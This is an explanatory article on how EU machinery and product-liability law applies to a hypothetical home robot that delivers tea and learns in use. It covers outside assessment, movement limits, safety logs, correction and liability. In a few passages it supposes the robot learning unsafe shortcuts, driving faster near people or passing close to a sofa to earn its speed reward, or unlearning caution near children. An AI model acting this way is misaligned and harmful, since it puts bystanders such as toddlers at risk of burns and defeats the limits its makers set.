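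Designers could also detect people with a laser scanner and a hand-written program. Devices that detect people fall into a less strict category of the regulation. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), manufacturers in that category can declare compliance themselves if they fully apply official standards that cover every relevant requirement. This gives manufacturers a reason to put hand-written limits around a learned policy, as a shield does, and not to use learning in the limits.

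### Does a frozen network count as "self-evolving"?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also networks that learned in the factory and no longer change. Intertek (2025) takes the broader view, arguing that the risks come from how a learned system works, regardless of when it learned. Intertek sells safety assessments, so it would gain business if regulators agreed.

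The recitals support both readings. European Union lawmakers justify outside assessment by citing dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen network can have all four. But they also exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its functions in the usual sense. The risk assessment rules fit the narrower reading better, because they refer to behaviour that is intended to evolve during the machine's life.

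Official guidance hasn't settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of a guide on 5 November 2026, none of which covers learned safety functions. The editors had not fully agreed on that text in October. Even the finished guide won't be binding, so a manufacturer whose child detector no longer learns would be wise to involve a notified body.

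A robot's behaviour can change even when its network's weights are fixed. The robot in the VLRLA experiments improved this way, by storing its earlier attempts in a memory, so it would be hard to call it incapable of evolving.

### What the manufacturer must foresee and limit

Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must identify its hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the injuries could be, and reduce the risks. The Machinery Regulation extends this to hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale from the way the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve. For example, if the tea robot is rewarded for fast deliveries, its manufacturer can foresee that it may learn to drive faster near people.

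Manufacturers must also reduce risks in a set order. They must first remove the hazard or minimise it through design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. A spill-proof lid therefore comes before a child detector, and a warning in the manual can't replace either.

For machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy, the regulation adds three requirements for the control system:

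- It must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must allow the recording of data about safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, which the manufacturer keeps for one year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

These requirements apply whether or not the learned part performs a safety function, so they cover the tea robot's delivery policy as well as its child detector.

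Heute's *Mähroboter* illustrates the limit on space with a robot mower that learns in use and must not start mowing the pavement. The limit gives less protection with a robot that delivers tea. If the robot sometimes works in the playroom, its movement space has to include that room, so it can carry a full cup past a toddler without leaving the space. "Defined task" is also vague for a general-purpose robot, because a manufacturer might define the task as "household work", which would exclude very little.

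The records also cover only the safety system's decisions, not the policy's reasons for choosing the playroom. At the earlier rates of 40 encounters with the child a day and one miss in 200, a year's records would cover 14,600 encounters, including 73 misses. If the records contained only the detector's output, each miss would look like an empty room. The manufacturer keeps the data solely to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, so this rule gives an injured guest no right to see it.

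Other provisions restrict what learning may change. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Even while the robot is learning, neither it nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. The machine's parameters must also not change in an uncontrolled way that could create one. Engineers commonly call a network's weights its parameters, so this provision could also apply to a robot that gradually unlearned slowing down near children.

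The requirement to correct the machine is broad but gives no deadline or method. An owner can press a stop button immediately, but retraining a network takes longer. Under the regulation, if the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet an objective fully, the design must come as close to it as possible.

### Changes after sale

A "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. A business that makes such a change must reassess the machine's conformity, but an owner who modifies a home robot for private use does not have to. Mondaq's *When AI Gets A Body* notes that fine-tuning a model in somebody else's robot could make a business the robot's legal manufacturer in this way.

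Learning planned by the manufacturer doesn't meet that definition, so the robot could behave quite differently after a year in a house without triggering a new assessment under this provision. The regulation instead relies on the manufacturer to have foreseen the hazards and set limits that learning can't change.

The robot must also be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and its control system must keep a log of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. After an accident, investigators could use the log to find out which version of the child detector the robot was using, but it wouldn't necessarily show what a separate delivery policy had learned that week.

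### How the AI Act and machinery law divide the work

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include some safety components in products. Machinery makers would have had to meet these requirements as well as those of the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, stopped most of the high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write matching health and safety requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

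According to EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, a manufacturer therefore won't in principle need a separate assessment under the AI Act. But for up to 18 months after January 2027, the tea robot may have to meet the Machinery Regulation's existing rules on self-evolving behaviour without the additional AI requirements. Those additional requirements are to reflect the AI Act's provisions on areas such as quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Monitoring would be particularly useful for a robot whose behaviour changes in the house.

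The omnibus also revised the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to a recital, systems meant only for convenience or automation don't perform a safety function. A policy for delivering tea has no safety function by that test, but it could still be a safety component because its failure could scald a child. How the Commission and the courts treat such policies will affect how much of a home robot the future requirements cover.

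### Beyond the European Union

Turkey has adopted similar rules. Dünya's *Sanayi makinelerinde kurallar değişti* reports that the government published a new machinery safety regulation on 16 October 2026 and gave businesses until 20 January 2027 to prepare. The regulation covers risks from software and AI-supported safety functions, and treats a business that substantially modifies a machine as its manufacturer. The preparation period has not ended, so nobody yet knows how the Turkish authorities will apply these rules to a robot that learns.

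### What the standards cover

Manufacturers usually prefer following a detailed technical standard to working out how to meet a general legal requirement. If the EU has officially cited a standard, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The minutes of the European Commission's expert group record a review of about 670 existing standards. The Commission plans to cite some of them with restrictions where they don't cover new requirements, including those on AI.

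The best-known robot standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers service robots that work close to people. Under a restricted citation, for example, the tea robot's manufacturer could rely on ISO 13482 for the danger of trapping somebody's fingers, but not for the danger that the robot learns to drive too fast.

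ISO has also been working on safety requirements for robots that must actively keep their balance, which are harder to stop safely. The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut the power to its motors once it has stopped, but a humanoid robot without power may fall on the person it stopped for. The tea robot avoids this problem because it has wheels. The regulation allows a machine to stop with the power on if it monitors the stop, and it requires that an emergency stop not create additional risks. If a learned network keeps the robot upright, as in Figure's Helix 02, a safe stop depends on learned behaviour. That network might then count as part of a safety function and need outside assessment.

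### When somebody gets hurt

Liability law decides who pays after an accident. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software and AI as products, and member states had to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, as Mondaq notes. It applies to products marketed after that date. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

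A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale affects the product. Suppose the tea robot was safe when it left the factory, then learned to save time by passing close to the sofa and burned somebody. If the fault lies in software that the manufacturer still controlled, the manufacturer can't avoid liability just by proving that the fault appeared later. It is less clear how much control a manufacturer has when the robot learns entirely inside the house and never contacts the company.

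### One robot, sold in two versions

Suppose the manufacturer starts selling the tea robot in February 2027. In one version, every network is frozen and the robot keeps no memory of earlier attempts. In the other, the child detector and the delivery policy continue learning in the home.

| | Frozen at sale | Learning in the home |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment of the child detector | Required only on the broader reading of "self-evolving" | Required |
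| Risk assessment | The robot as sold and any software updates already planned | Also the foreseeable results of its learning |
| Limits on task and movement space | These special limits apply only on the broader reading | Apply |
| Changes to safety limits | The robot can't make any by itself | Forbidden if they could create a hazard |
| Liability for a burn | Depends on whether the robot was as safe as people could expect | The court also considers the effect of its learning |

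The manufacturer could reduce the legal burden on the learning version by freezing the child detector and letting only the delivery policy learn. The question about outside assessment would then be the same for both versions. The special limits on task and movement space would still apply to the learning version, because they apply whichever part of the robot learns.

The European Commission may have trouble finding out whether these rules work in homes. It can move products into a stricter category if accident data show a serious risk, but its current study of machinery accidents focuses on workplaces. The researchers tried to include the European Injury Database, which would have added accidents outside work, but found its structure incompatible with their other data.

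### Injury, wishes and norms

Most of these requirements concern physical injury, and they protect bystanders as well as users. The Machinery Regulation defines an "exposed person" as anybody in a danger zone, including people who have never given the robot instructions, such as a toddler.

The regulation deals only briefly with how people experience a machine. Manufacturers must reduce the discomfort and psychological stress that operators face. Where relevant, they must also adapt a self-evolving machine so that it responds to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures or facial expressions, and tells operators what it is going to do and why. This last duty is close to Arnold and colleagues' demand that a robot be able to give reasons. If the tea robot could explain its route only by saying that it resembled the demonstrations, that explanation might not be good enough.

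But an operator is somebody who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. That probably includes the person who orders the tea but not two guests in the hallway, so the robot has no clear duty to explain to them why it is pushing past. Another provision requires manufacturers to take account of stress caused by interacting with a machine. This might protect guests whom the robot frightens, but it would be hard to apply to guests who merely find the robot rude.

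Users' wishes get even less protection. A robot that brings weak tea to someone who likes it strong breaks none of these safety rules, though the buyer may have a complaint under ordinary consumer law. Unfair treatment is covered when it creates a safety hazard. If the child detector misses some children more often because of their skin colour, the manufacturer has to deal with it. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems also address bias, but the Commission has to translate them into health and safety requirements for machinery, and those may not cover unfairness that injures nobody, such as a robot learning to serve a quiet grandmother last.
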